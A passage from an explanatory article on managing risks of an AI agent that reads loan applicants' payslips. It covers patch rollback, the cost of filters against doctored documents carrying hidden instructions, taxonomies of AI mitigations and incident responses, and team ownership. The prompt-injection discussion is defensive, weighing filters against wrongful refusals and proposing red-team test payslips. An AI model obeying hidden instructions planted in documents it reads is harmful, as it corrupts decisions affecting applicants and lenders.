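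An emergency change should also expire, perhaps after 30 days. If the validators had not approved it by then, the lender would send the affected files to loan officers rather than restore the old version, because that would bring back the vulnerability.

When one team rolls back a faulty patch, it restores its own software but does not reverse what another team has already done with the faulty output. Iyer calls this rollback asymmetry. If a patch caused the software to misread incomes for three days, the lender would have processed about 1,000 applications in that time, and somebody would have to find and correct the wrong decisions.

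Some changes occur without the lender requesting them. Researchers cited by Iyer measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI had disclosed little about its updates. By running the 300-file test every night, the lender could notice such a change even if its supplier did not announce it.

### Strict filters and honest applicants

The simplest defence against hidden instructions is to refuse any application whose documents contain hidden text, but this would also turn away many honest applicants. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text behind the image of a page so that people can search it, and an applicant who scanned her payslip at a library would not know it was there.

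Suppose 20 of the lender's 10,000 applications are doctored, and a strict filter stops 90% of the doctored applications and 3% of the honest ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 299 | 9,681 | 9,980 |
| Total | 317 | 9,683 | 10,000 |

About 94% of the people the filter stopped would be honest. If the lender refused everyone it stopped, it would avoid $54,000 in bad loans. But it would also lose roughly $215,000 in profit, because about 72% of the honest ones, or 215 people, would otherwise have received a loan and repaid it.

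Those error rates are invented, and the lender would have to measure its own. It could run the filter for a month with blocking turned off, then check the flagged files by hand. It should also compare the rates for scans, phone photographs and files directly from payroll software, to check whether the filter stops more people who have no computer at home.

A better use of the filter is to strip the hidden text and send the file for an income check. At 15 minutes each, 317 checks would take about 79 hours a month, roughly half of one officer's time. Honest applicants would wait a little longer but would still get a decision based on their finances. The lender should tell them it needs to confirm a document, without suggesting that it suspects fraud.

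### A catalogue of 831 measures

The lender's nine controls are a small selection of those available. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations, which they defined as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The mitigations came from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the NIST profile for generative AI, a draft EU code of practice and a proposed Californian law. After trying several ways to sort them, they settled on four categories and 23 subcategories, which make up the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy.

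| Category | Measures | Share | Most common type | A rare type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) | Protection against conflicts of interest (8) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) | User rights and recourse (19) |
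| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | | |

The MIT categories group measures by type, while the lender's table groups them by problem. For example, testing for wrong scores and testing for hidden instructions fall in the same MIT subcategory, so a lender could tick off "testing and auditing" after doing only one of them. Saeri and colleagues also found that many measures come without any statement of the risk they address, and recommend that researchers fill this gap.

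The counts are a poor guide to importance. Two long government documents, from NIST and the UK, supplied 45% of all the measures. Most of the 13 documents cover companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, not lenders, which may be why only five mention rights and recourse for users. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well any measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with the others. The taxonomy can help the lender spot a control it has overlooked, but it can't help the lender choose between fast patches and full validation.

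### What organisations do after an incident

The 831 measures are recommendations. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used news reports to find out what organisations actually do. The study combined 9,705 articles from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every response mentioned in them. The model found responses in about 6,900 of the articles.

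The model then grouped the responses in batches. The researchers compared its groups with the MIT taxonomy by hand and added nine subcategories for responses that did not fit. Two of these, incident investigation and training or support, went into existing categories. The other seven needed four new categories:

- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing its use in one country.
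- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines.
- Economic, financial and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on government contracts.
- Avoidance and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred.

GPT-5-mini assigned up to five of the resulting 32 subcategories to the responses in each article, producing 23,994 labels in total. Of these, 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories, so the original taxonomy had left out a large part of the responses to incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, dividing the new labels by the 14,365 old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

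The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and revised their instructions until they were satisfied, but give no accuracy rate. They also counted articles rather than incidents, so a scandal with fifty news stories could count fifty times as much as one with a single story. Promises can count as responses alongside completed actions. The worked example, about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, lists both the company's statement that thousands of people would be working to flag content and its removal of more than 50 channels.

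Despite its title, the study measures which responses were used, not how effective they were. It does not compare how often harm recurred after different responses, and Popchanovska and colleagues call their taxonomy "primarily descriptive and evaluative". Denial would not count as a mitigation under Saeri and colleagues' definition, because it reduces the organisation's liability without making the harm less likely.

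Xiao and colleagues counted by incident instead, using GPT-4 Turbo to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents from one of the same databases. In a sample of 200, its classifications matched those of human coders for 87% of the actions.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Start of legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
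| Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent end to a product or feature | 4% |

Public statements were almost five times as common as design changes and eight times as common as compensation. The 11% for design changes is probably too low, because some companies surely correct their models without publicity. But companies have little reason to hide compensation that would improve their reputation, so its rarity suggests that many injured people receive nothing.

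The lender cannot tell from either study which response to choose. It can collect some evidence itself by recording each repair and checking whether the same fault returns. For example, after it starts stripping hidden text, it can plant new doctored payslips every month and compare how often they succeed with the rate before the repair.

### Separate teams or one AI risk team

Somebody has to run these checks and settle the conflicts between them. The lender could assign model errors to validators, attacks to security staff and complaints to compliance officers. Each group would have the right skills, and the validators could criticise a security patch without criticising their own manager. But the teams could miss a problem that none of them checks for. The validators might test the scoring model with correct incomes while security staff check for intruders and compliance officers read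 refusal letters. All three teams could report good results while the agent copied a false income into the file.

A single AI risk team would be more likely to see the whole process, and it could weigh fraud losses and wrongful refusals together. But urgent work tends to displace slow work, so after a wave of forged payslips the team's head might move the validators to fraud cases and leave nobody to examine refusals like the nurse's. The team might also end up judging its own work, because the people who designed a filter would be close colleagues of those who had to report how many honest applicants it stopped.

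Iyer's *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* proposes something between the two. Teams stay separate, but every point where responsibility could get lost has a named owner, a warning signal and somebody with the power to act. It covers five such points: the tools an agent uses, the sequence of actions it takes, the boundary between its output and the next system, the model version, and unannounced changes.

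The boundary matters most for the lender, whose agent produces an uncertain reading of a payslip that the scoring model then treats as an exact income. Iyer's public example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system treated averaged incomes as people's actual fortnightly earnings and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. That system used arithmetic rather than a learned model, but in both cases a later stage treated an earlier stage's estimate as a fact.

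Iyer tested the proposal only on paper. She defined three kinds of team and scored how well each could detect, contain and escalate imagined failures. The team that relied most on AI agents had poor coverage in five of 15 scenarios, and giving it owners for tools, action sequences and boundaries removed all five gaps. As she acknowledges, this result follows largely from her assumption that such teams lack those owners. Three senior engineering managers recognised her categories and scenarios in 90 of 94 ratings. Two of them wanted systems that could handle uncertain inputs but did not expect their organisations to build them. Nobody has yet shown that real teams with this structure have fewer or shorter incidents.

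Even so, naming owners takes little effort, and the lender could try it without reorganising its three teams. It could send every suspected failure to one shared list, which a representative of each team would review daily. Iyer suggests that the two teams on either side of a boundary jointly name its owner. The owner should be one person, because two joint owners could each wait for the other to act. For the income figure, the owner might be the head of credit analysis, who would have the authority to reject the agent's readings and require a check against bank statements.

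When the teams disagree about a patch or a filter, the executive responsible for the agent should decide within a fixed time and record the reasons. She would need estimates of the losses from waiting and of the number of honest applicants the change might harm, and the security team should not prepare both.
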